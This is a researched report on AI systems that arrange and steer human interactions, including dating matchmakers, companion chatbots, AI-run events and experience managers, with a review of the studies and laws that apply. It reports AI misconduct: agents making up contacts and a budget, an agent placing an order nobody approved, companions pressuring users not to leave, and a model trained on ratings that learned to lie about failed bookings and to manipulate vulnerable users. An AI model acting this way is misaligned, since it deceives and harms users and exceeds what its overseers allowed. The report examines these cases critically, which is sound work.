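AI systems now make some of the decisions that producers make on a reality programme. A dating service can choose who meets, and software in a game can decide when enemies attack the players. Few systems control a whole situation as a producer does, so it is useful to sort them by the part they control.

| What the system controls | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Stage |
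|---|---|---|
| Who meets whom | Amata, a dating service in New York | Commercial service |
| One side of a relationship | Ani, a character in the Grok app | Commercial service |
| Who comes to an event, when and where | A gathering in a San Francisco park | Experiments |
| What happens in a group | An evening hosted by AI models | Demonstrations and art |
| The events of a game or story | An interactive *Little Red Riding Hood* | Prototypes, though simpler versions have been on sale since 2008 |

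### Matching people

Amata arranges about 2,000 first dates a month, its spokesperson told Axios (*AI wants to be your wingman*, 2026). Users who agree to the AI's choice of partner pay $20 for a "date token", and the app plans the details. Anyone who cancels two dates in a row temporarily can't get new matches. This penalty is mild compared with the $50,000 that *Love Is Blind* participants could owe for leaving, and it protects the other person from being stood up.

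Known, a rival in San Francisco, also controls what people learn about each other. It has no profiles, and users can't chat in the app before they meet. They talk to an AI matchmaker, pay $15 to secure a date, and rely on the software to assess the other person. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a Known event that could have been staged for television, where guests received envelopes naming their AI-chosen match.

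Older apps are adding similar features. Tinder's Chemistry, which reached the United States and Canada in March 2026, recommends matches and, with the user's permission, can scan their photos for signs of personality and interests, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026). Grindr's Edge, which costs $120 a month, assesses compatibility and recommends dates. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, but that these subscribers bring in more than 80% of its revenue.

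How a service earns money affects what its owner wants the software to achieve. An owner who sells subscriptions has a reason to keep people on the app, while one who sells tokens for dates has a reason to get people to a date, although people may buy another token if the evening is disappointing.

AI can also make non-romantic introductions. In June 2026, people at a month-long "popup village" in California used personal AI agents that looked for useful contacts for them. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents. The system identified 9,688 possible connections but showed people 572, so residents never saw about 94% of them. It recorded 147 connections in which the people began chatting.

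The agents negotiated with one another before they told anyone. For the connections that people accepted, the median negotiation lasted 4.9 seconds, and it took a median of 20 hours for both people to say yes. About twenty residents gained some control by writing their own rules for how their agents should negotiate. An agent could still be wrong about the person it represented, and one early tester found that theirs had invented details about them.

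### Playing one side of a relationship

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. Unlike a matchmaker, who has to wait and see how two people get on, the chatbot is one of the two parties and can adjust its behaviour with every reply. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. One of them, Ani, has an affection score that changes with the user's behaviour, so the relationship has a reward rule, much as a game show does.

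Companies have also staged these relationships in public. Supercar Blondie's *A New York bar hosted dates between humans and AI companions* describes a two-night Valentine's pop-up in Manhattan where guests sat at a table with a chatbot on a phone stand. Some already had an AI partner, and others came to meet one. The organisers arranged dim lighting and soft music, as the producers of a dating show would.

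### Recruiting people and organising events

AI agents have brought strangers together in person since at least June 2025. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, several AI models share a chat room and each have a computer with internet access. Four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, listened to the story and voted on how it should branch.

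AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the agents needed a lot of help to organise their event. The agents wrote the story, built the sign-up form, publicised the event, and recruited a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, to run it in person. But o3, an OpenAI model, made up a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts. The agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. The search for a venue went so badly that after 20 days AI Digest asked them to pick a park instead.

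AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* found that models from the end of 2025 were much better at staying on task than earlier ones. Agents also recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, when outsiders could no longer advise them in the chat.

Early in 2026, the agents signed up 13 volunteers to clean parks in New York and San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, their documents gave the wrong address for the New York park, which would have sent people to a different park three miles away. An agent noticed shortly before the event. The account comes from an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, but an ordinary mistake like this can put people in the wrong place even when the agent isn't pursuing a bad objective.

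The next San Francisco event was held in a hired hall on 13 June 2026. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), another AI-written summary, describes how the work was divided. Schiavo, now assigned to assist the agents, offered them a choice of venues, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. The agents handled the schedule, the printed materials and much of the publicity. One agent tested the plans by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found an activity where that guest would have got stuck.

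Claims that an AI organised an event by itself deserve some suspicion. The website of OpenClaw Manchester (2026), a technology meetup held on 1 April, credits its organisation "entirely" to an agent called Gaskell. But Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a team of seven agents overseen by three humans. One of the agents lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order that nobody had approved.

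### Hosting a group

The San Francisco agents had more trouble running the evening than planning it. They spoke to the guests through synthetic voices, with Schiavo giving them cues. One took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue, and another missed its turn twice. The agents also identified what was on camera so poorly that they were unlikely to notice if a guest was upset. When a guest held up a coat hanger, one agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle.

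*HOST*, a performance commissioned by the Music Center in Los Angeles, gives software much more influence over how guests treat one another. Each guest wears an earpiece and sets an intention for the party. The software listens to the conversation and gives each person private instructions on what to say or do. Guests can ignore the instructions, but they can't know whether a compliment was the speaker's own or came from the software. Everyone at the party has accepted this uncertainty. The same software would deceive a guest who was the only one without an earpiece.

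These are an artwork and a demonstration. In-person AI hosting is at a much earlier stage than AI matchmaking.

### How an experience manager works

An experience manager is software that monitors participants and changes events to steer their experience. The term comes from game research, but the same method could be used to run a conversation, such as an online discussion among four strangers.

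The system first observes what it can, such as who speaks, for how long and what they say. From this it estimates how each person feels. If a guest named Maya has said nothing for five minutes, she may be bored, offended or busy with something else, and the system can only estimate how likely each explanation is. It then intervenes, perhaps by asking Maya a question or raising a subject on which she and another guest disagree. Finally, it measures the response. If Maya starts talking, the system may count the intervention as a success even if she is only defending herself.

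The best-known experience manager is the "AI Director" in *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 Valve game in which four players fight through crowds of zombies to reach safety. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* explains that the Director gives each player a score for "emotional intensity". The score rises when a zombie injures the player, in proportion to the damage, and when the player is incapacitated or goes over a ledge. It also rises when a zombie dies nearby, with a larger increase for closer zombies. It falls over time, except while zombies are actively attacking.

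The Director uses the scores to run a repeating cycle:

| Phase | What the Director does |
|---|---|
| Build up | Sends the full range of ordinary threats until intensity passes a set peak |
| Sustain peak | Keeps them coming for another three to five seconds |
| Peak fade | Cuts the threats to a minimum and waits for intensity to fall |
| Relax | Keeps threats low for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the players have moved far enough ahead |

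The peak fade prevents a fight that is still going on from using up the players' rest.

The Director follows the highest of the four players' scores. If one player is at 90 and the others are at 20, the average is 37.5, but the Director responds to the 90. A system that used the average would keep sending zombies at a team with one overwhelmed member. Using the highest score is a good choice for any group, though Booth presents it as a matter of pacing.

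The game includes rest periods to improve the drama. Booth writes that constant combat is tiring and long quiet periods are boring, and he links a game's replay value to continuing sales. The most powerful enemies are exempt from the cycle, so players can meet one during a rest period.

The Director's measure of emotion is crude. A veteran enjoying the chaos and a beginner close to panic get the same score if the same things happen to them. As Booth describes it, the Director also does not learn from experience. It reacts to the players, but the designers chose the thresholds and timings, and they could read the rules to find out why the zombies came.

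### What language models add

The Director can only send what its designers have built. A manager that uses a language model can interpret whatever a player types and invent events in response. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the model makes the story decisions, the manager can no longer easily anticipate them or keep them within the author's limits.

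To remedy this, they combine the model with an explicit record of the story's world. The record is a list of facts. Every event has preconditions that must be true before it can happen and effects that change the list. Suppose a player in *Little Red Riding Hood* types that she gives the wolf her basket. The model looks for an existing action that matches and writes a new one if there is none. The system carries out the action only if its preconditions are met, for example that the girl has the basket and the wolf is present. Researchers can then retrace the whole session step by step.

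Clerc and colleagues compared three managers on this story. The first generates new actions and occasionally adds random events. The second does the same, but if the story reaches a dead end, it searches for a series of events that could lead to an ending. The third lets the other characters act for themselves. None was best on all four criteria: the player's freedom, the manager's control, faithfulness to the author's intentions, and robustness.

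Checking preconditions rules out impossible events but not cruel ones. When the system searches for a way out of a dead end, it gives a score of 1 to a continuation that can reach the story's goal and 0 to one that can't, without considering the player's feelings. This hardly matters in a fairy tale, but it would if the wolf were another member of the public.

Managers of this kind remain research prototypes, as does *OPEN-THEATRE* (2025), a free toolkit for dramas in which the user plays one character and language models play the rest. A manager working with real people could control what they see and hear, but not what they do. Unlike the Director, however, a language model can detect signs of jealousy in a person's message and write a reply that makes the jealousy worse.

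### What the system is told to maximise

Whether a system would send that reply depends largely on its objective, the quantity that it tries to make as large as possible. Suppose an app pairs strangers for conversation. For each possible pairing, let *T* be the expected minutes of use and *p* the chance that the pairing causes a case of serious distress. Let *w* be the weight on distress, meaning the number of minutes of use that the system would give up to avoid one case. The system picks the pairing with the highest score:

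score = *T* − *w* × *p*

In this invented example, a calm pairing yields 20 minutes and a 1% chance of serious distress, so it scores 20 − 0.01*w*. A hostile pairing yields 30 minutes and a 6% chance, so it scores 30 − 0.06*w*.

| Weight on one case of distress (*w*) | Calm pairing | Hostile pairing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 | 30 | Hostile |
| 100 minutes | 19 | 24 | Hostile |
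| 200 minutes | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 500 minutes | 15 | 0 | Calm |

Over 1,000 pairings, choosing the hostile option adds 10,000 minutes of use and 50 cases of distress, or 200 minutes for each extra case. The system therefore chooses the hostile option unless its objective gives one case of distress more weight than 200 minutes of use. A developer who leaves distress out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, perhaps without realising it.

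Underreporting can make a sensible weight too low. If only one distressed user in five reports their distress, the system estimates the risks at 0.2% and 1.2%, a difference of one percentage point instead of five. It will then choose the hostile pairing unless the weight is above 1,000 minutes, so a developer who had carefully chosen 500 would get the wrong result.

A fixed limit on risk has the same weakness. If the developer forbids any pairing with more than a 2% chance of distress, the system has to choose the calm pairing, whatever the weight. But when distress is underreported in the data, the hostile pairing appears to carry a risk of only 1.2%, so the limit allows it.

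A company's interest in keeping its users gives them some protection, because distressed users may leave. If each case of distress reduces future use of the app by 300 minutes, and the system's objective includes those minutes, the system will choose the calm pairing even if the objective gives no weight to distress itself. This protection disappears if the objective includes only today's minutes. It also doesn't help a user who is miserable but keeps coming back to continue the argument.

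### Conflict that nobody intended

A system can learn to make hostile pairings without anyone telling it to look for hostility. Suppose the app pairs people at random for a week and records how long they talk. Pairs who disagree about immigration talk for 30 minutes on average, and other pairs talk for 20. Software that learns from these records will start to pair people who disagree. It can do this without a concept of conflict, as long as it has some information that predicts a long session, such as the groups people follow. The engineers may see only that average use has risen.

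In the online game *ARC Raiders*, players can cooperate or attack one another, and the developer, Embark Studios, uses their past behaviour to decide whom they meet. Embark's chief executive confirmed that more aggressive players are put in games with more fighting between players, according to TechRadar's *Yes, Arc Raiders does matchmake you based on how friendly or aggressive*. Insider Gaming reports that the system first looks for squads of equal size and then for a similar style of play, which Embark says "reduces friction". Peaceful players can still meet aggressive ones, as Mein-MMO's *ARC Raiders finally breaks down matchmaking, debunking myths* notes. Embark could also use the same records to deliberately put peaceful players among aggressive ones.

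Problems can also arise when every system does its job properly for its own user. In the Californian village, the agents found so many promising introductions that people's schedules overflowed. After one talk, four or five people messaged a participant, Ivan Vendrov, asking to meet, and arranging the meetings became a burden. Each request may have been a good idea for the person who sent it. To prevent this, an agent would have had to weigh the demands on Vendrov's time against the benefit to its own user.

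## What have studies of such AI systems found?

Software can influence what people write, whom they talk to and how long they stay in a conversation, and it can sometimes help a group agree. Most studies have tested one kind of control at a time, such as the information people see or the replies a chatbot gives. Two internet companies ran the best-known early experiments before language models could hold a good conversation, and neither asked its users for specific consent.

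### Facebook's feed and OkCupid's false scores

For a week in January 2012, Facebook's software hid some friends' posts from 689,003 people. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group, some containing negative words from another, and a similar share of posts at random from control groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock then counted the emotional words in these people's own posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

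People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest change was a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words, or one word in a thousand. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so this was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

Kramer and his co-authors concluded that emotions spread through social networks. But they measured the words people used rather than their moods, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may withhold good news out of tact. The tiny average effect could also hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed, and the paper gives no separate result for them.

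The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, responded that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook was not required to follow the federal rules on research. It also already filtered everyone's feed, and could have made the same change as a product test without telling anyone.

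The dating site OkCupid openly defended running such tests on its users. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), one of its founders described how the site told pairs that its software rated a 30% match that they were a 90% match. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. The site also told some good matches that they were bad ones. People did best when they were well matched and knew it, but Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility worked as well as the truth.

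He did not say how many users took part, and four messages are weak evidence that two people like each other. One user commented under the post that she had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, hoping things would improve because their score was above 90%. OkCupid told users the correct percentage afterwards, but some well-matched pairs may have already dismissed each other.

OkCupid's users could read a profile and disagree with the score. A false score might have more influence on a service like Known, which has no profiles.

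### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments there that language models had written. The forum's rules forbade this, and the team told neither the users nor the volunteer moderators.

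According to the team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised one, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the system produced 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted.

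That check did not stop the accounts from inventing life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release, and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity. The team's instructions to its profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

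| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

The AI comments clearly did well, but the table probably overstates their success. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but less than half the rate for personalised comments. The human comments also included hastily written ones, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others.

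Profiling users made almost no difference to how persuasive the replies were. The gap between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the team intruded on users' privacy for little or no gain. The effect of the invented identities is less clear, because the draft does not separate the effect of a good argument from that of a false life story.

The team had applied to the university's ethics committee a year earlier, in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rules. In its draft, the team said only that the committee had approved the study.

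The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory at Cornell University, worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The team replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

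The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first refused to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, stopped using the data and decided not to publish, which the university described as their own choice. The draft had already circulated, so withholding the paper did little to keep the results private, but it left outsiders unable to check them properly.

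The draft also said that no user had ever suspected the accounts of using AI. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward. Both statements may be true, since Reddit can see signs of automation that ordinary users can't.

Other researchers have studied the same questions without deceiving a community. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants gave consent, knew they were talking to an AI, and received corrections to any false claims before they left. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes a platform built for comparing all-human discussion groups with groups that included AI agents, with or without personas. Researchers afterwards asked participants whether they thought any member of their group had been an AI. These designs give up only some realism, although people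 may behave differently when they know they are in a study, as the Zurich team argued.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some users of companion chatbots say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. The company can tell from a goodbye that it is about to lose the user's attention.

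The team collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular companion apps. Another language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, although it had less reason to keep them because it is a public benefit corporation with no paid extras.

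The team then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 others read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

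| Reply to the farewell | Example | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | There is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

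All five tactics kept people talking. The most effective one added about three messages and 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages, sounds large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye.

That tactic, hinting at something the user would miss, also did not make people significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that tests replies and keeps whichever retains the most users would therefore settle on this tactic, since users are least likely to leave over it. Replies that are clingy or try to restrain the user put people off, so market pressure might make them less common.

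The guilt-inducing messages worked, but statistical tests linked people's extra messages to curiosity and anger and found no such role for guilt or enjoyment. Jessie was a stranger, however, and guilt may matter more after months of daily conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, in which 75% of people repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. When Jessie pretended to grab one person, they offered to come back after eight in the evening. Similarly, Begue found that agreeable people gave stronger shocks in the French game-show experiment.

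The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so real users might leave faster, or find it harder to leave a companion they love. Lawsuits against AI companion companies allege much worse harm than losing a minute, but De Freitas and colleagues did not measure lasting harm and left it for future research.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) give a better picture of long relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and most shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some made unwanted sexual advances or baited users into arguments, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had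 posted about their experiences, so these cases may be more dramatic than most. But the chats are direct evidence that commercial products have behaved this way.

Companions also have benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to one reduced loneliness. But Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some people, the relationship took time and energy away from other people. The same companion could make someone less lonely in the short term and less likely to go out and see people later.

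### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can produce clingy replies without anyone writing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally how a model could learn manipulation from users' ratings. The models it tested are now outdated, and the main one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small even then.

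The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Training made the model more likely to produce replies like those that earned a thumbs up, and the cycle repeated. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see that the booking had failed. The model had begun with safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

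These results partly reflect how the researchers set up the users, since few people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

An engineer who looks only at average behaviour could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of the 2%, and otherwise usually includes only one or two. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed almost no difference between this model and the original. The Director in *Left 4 Dead* avoids a similar problem by tracking the most stressed player instead of the average.

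The remedies only partly helped. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process, which improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

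The experiment had no human users, so it shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The concern became more realistic in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

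Later research has found related behaviour in ordinary models. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a benchmark that detected manipulative patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. It also cites work in which people who recognised manipulation said it had influenced them anyway, so warning users is unlikely to be enough. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2025 finding that models approve of users' actions much more often than people do, and that this approval makes users less willing to repair a relationship. Two friends who quarrel and each consult a flattering chatbot may both become more certain that they are right.

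### AI that helps groups agree

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

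*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested the AI mediator with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, and that group members' views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference. The system also incorporated dissenting views instead of just siding with the majority.

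The Habermas Machine and the manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained both produce text meant to win people's approval. The manipulative model could tell each user something different in private, but the Habermas Machine has to write one statement that all five members of a group can read and criticise. Flattering one member is therefore of little use if it annoys the other four. Members also write to the system, not to one another, so it has never had to calm a quarrel.

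Agreement may also mean less than it seems. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's criticism that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free discussion it is meant to serve. The objection is fair when the group has good reason to disagree. A tenant and a landlord may both endorse a vague statement about fairness that leaves the tenant no better off.

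Newer trials of AI facilitators in live discussions have had less striking results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people discussed how to divide money between charities. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 whether they had no facilitator, one that summarised the discussion or one that followed a set of principles. Scores for feeling heard were 4.5 without the AI and 4.4 with it. The facilitator did no obvious harm, but this kind of task rarely causes much conflict between strangers.

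*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared an expert AI facilitator with one that had learned its own approach. Groups with the learned version did about as well on feeling heard, productivity and task outcome, while the facilitator spoke 25% less often. Members of these groups also gave ratings closer to one another's for how safe and included they felt. This is encouraging because a good average can hide one miserable member, although ratings also become more similar if everyone feels equally bad. The two facilitators worked with different participants in separate studies, and the paper warns against treating the comparison as randomised.

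### Lasting harm

Nobody has yet measured how often people suffer lasting harm in groups that an AI has arranged. Facebook counted words for a week, OkCupid counted messages, and the Zurich team counted deltas. De Freitas and colleagues tracked people for at most ten minutes after they said goodbye. Even the newer trials tend to measure reactions to the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, tracks how certain, prepared and empathetic people feel at each stage of an experiment. This is a sensible way to study a debate, but it would not detect distress a month later.

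The evidence that software can influence people is much stronger, because several of these experiments assigned people at random and recorded what they did. The evidence that commercial companions use manipulative tactics is also strong, since it comes from their own replies. The evidence of benefits is respectable but narrower, and comes mostly from calm discussions among people who had agreed to take part. None of this evidence can be used to calculate a rate of harm, because an extra 82 seconds with a chatbot may be trivial for one person but the start of a sleepless night for another.

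A trial could measure that rate at a feasible cost. If 1% of people in randomly formed groups developed serious distress within six months, and 2% did in groups that an AI formed to maximise conversation, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because people in the same group affect one another, using groups of four might raise this to about 3,000 per arm, or 6,000 in all. That is slightly more than took part in the Habermas Machine research, although following people for six months would cost more than holding a single discussion.

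The researchers would also have to keep track of people who quit, since the most distressed may leave first. A large platform could recruit 6,000 volunteers in a day and already records who talks to whom. It would still have to ask the volunteers how they were afterwards, and their answers might reflect badly on the platform.

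## What does the law require of these AI systems?

The people who plan a confrontation on television usually work for one production company. With AI, control is more often divided between the developer and the deployer, and someone else may use the system to run an event. Each may owe a duty of care to the people involved, but most of the new AI laws bind only one or two of the three.

### When an AI host starts a quarrel

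Suppose a company called Roundtable sells an AI host for online group chats. The host runs on a larger developer's language model. Nadia uses it for an evening with her neighbours. In a private message, the host falsely tells one guest, Omar, that another, Priya, has called him a fraud. Omar insults Priya in front of everyone, and she becomes depressed.

Roundtable bears most of the responsibility if it trained the host to keep guests talking without giving any weight to their distress. It chose that objective, it can read the records of every evening, and it could have tested the host on volunteers first. The developer is more responsible if its model invents accusations regardless of what its customers ask for, especially if it knew this and did not warn them. Nadia is responsible if she asked the host to start an argument, or if she watched the quarrel start and let it continue. Omar chose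 his own words, but that does not excuse the companies. In the KHJ case, the radio station was liable for a crash even though a teenager's reckless driving had caused it.

The three parties also know different things. The developer doesn't know about Nadia's neighbours, Roundtable can't see how the developer trained the model, and only Nadia knows that Omar and Priya fell out last year. A single television producer could have all of this information. The companies can agree on who pays if something goes wrong, but that agreement would not stop Priya, who never signed it, from suing either of them.

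### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act applies to both companies but probably exempts Nadia, because its duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation. National authorities enforce the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met. Someone must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

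Roundtable's host meets the first two conditions because it lied to Omar. It probably meets the third as well. The full wording in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* requires that the technique impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and Omar's decision to insult Priya was based on false information. The host had not deceived Priya, who was the one harmed, but the ban expressly includes harm to "another person or group of persons", so it can apply to a system that uses one guest to hurt another.

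Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate, although the ban uses the word "purposefully." This matters because a model can become manipulative without being instructed to, as happened with the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Act's introductory text refers to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Months of depression would probably qualify, but one unpleasant evening would not. Although OkCupid's false compatibility scores were deceptive and changed whom people wrote to, a dull two-hour date that resulted from them would not count as significant harm.

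It is also unclear how likely the harm has to be. In the earlier invented example of an app that pairs strangers, a hostile pairing had a 6% chance of causing serious distress. The harm is unlikely for any one pair, but about 60 cases are expected among 1,000 such pairs, so a regulator who looked at the whole service could reasonably call the harm likely. The reference to a "group of persons" gives some support to looking at the whole service.

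Even so, the pairing alone may not break the ban. If an app introduces two people who will probably argue, but tells them nothing false about each other, it has not obviously used a manipulative technique on either of them.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to "operators", anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The operator is usually the deployer, and a developer is included only if it offers the chatbot to the public itself.

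The law defines a companion chatbot as software that converses in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Roundtable's host might qualify if it remembered guests from one evening to the next. Software that only chose the guests would not, because it would not converse with them. The law exempts customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

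An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must report each year how often it made these referrals. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

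New York's first law, in force since November 2025, has similar duties but a narrower definition. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as software designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Software that does only two of these falls outside the law. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires them to notify users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general enforces these duties and can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025).

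Roundtable could comply with both laws by labelling its host as an AI and referring anyone in crisis to a helpline, even if the host lied to Omar.

### Design rules for children

In autumn 2026 both states went much further, but only to protect people under 18. California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

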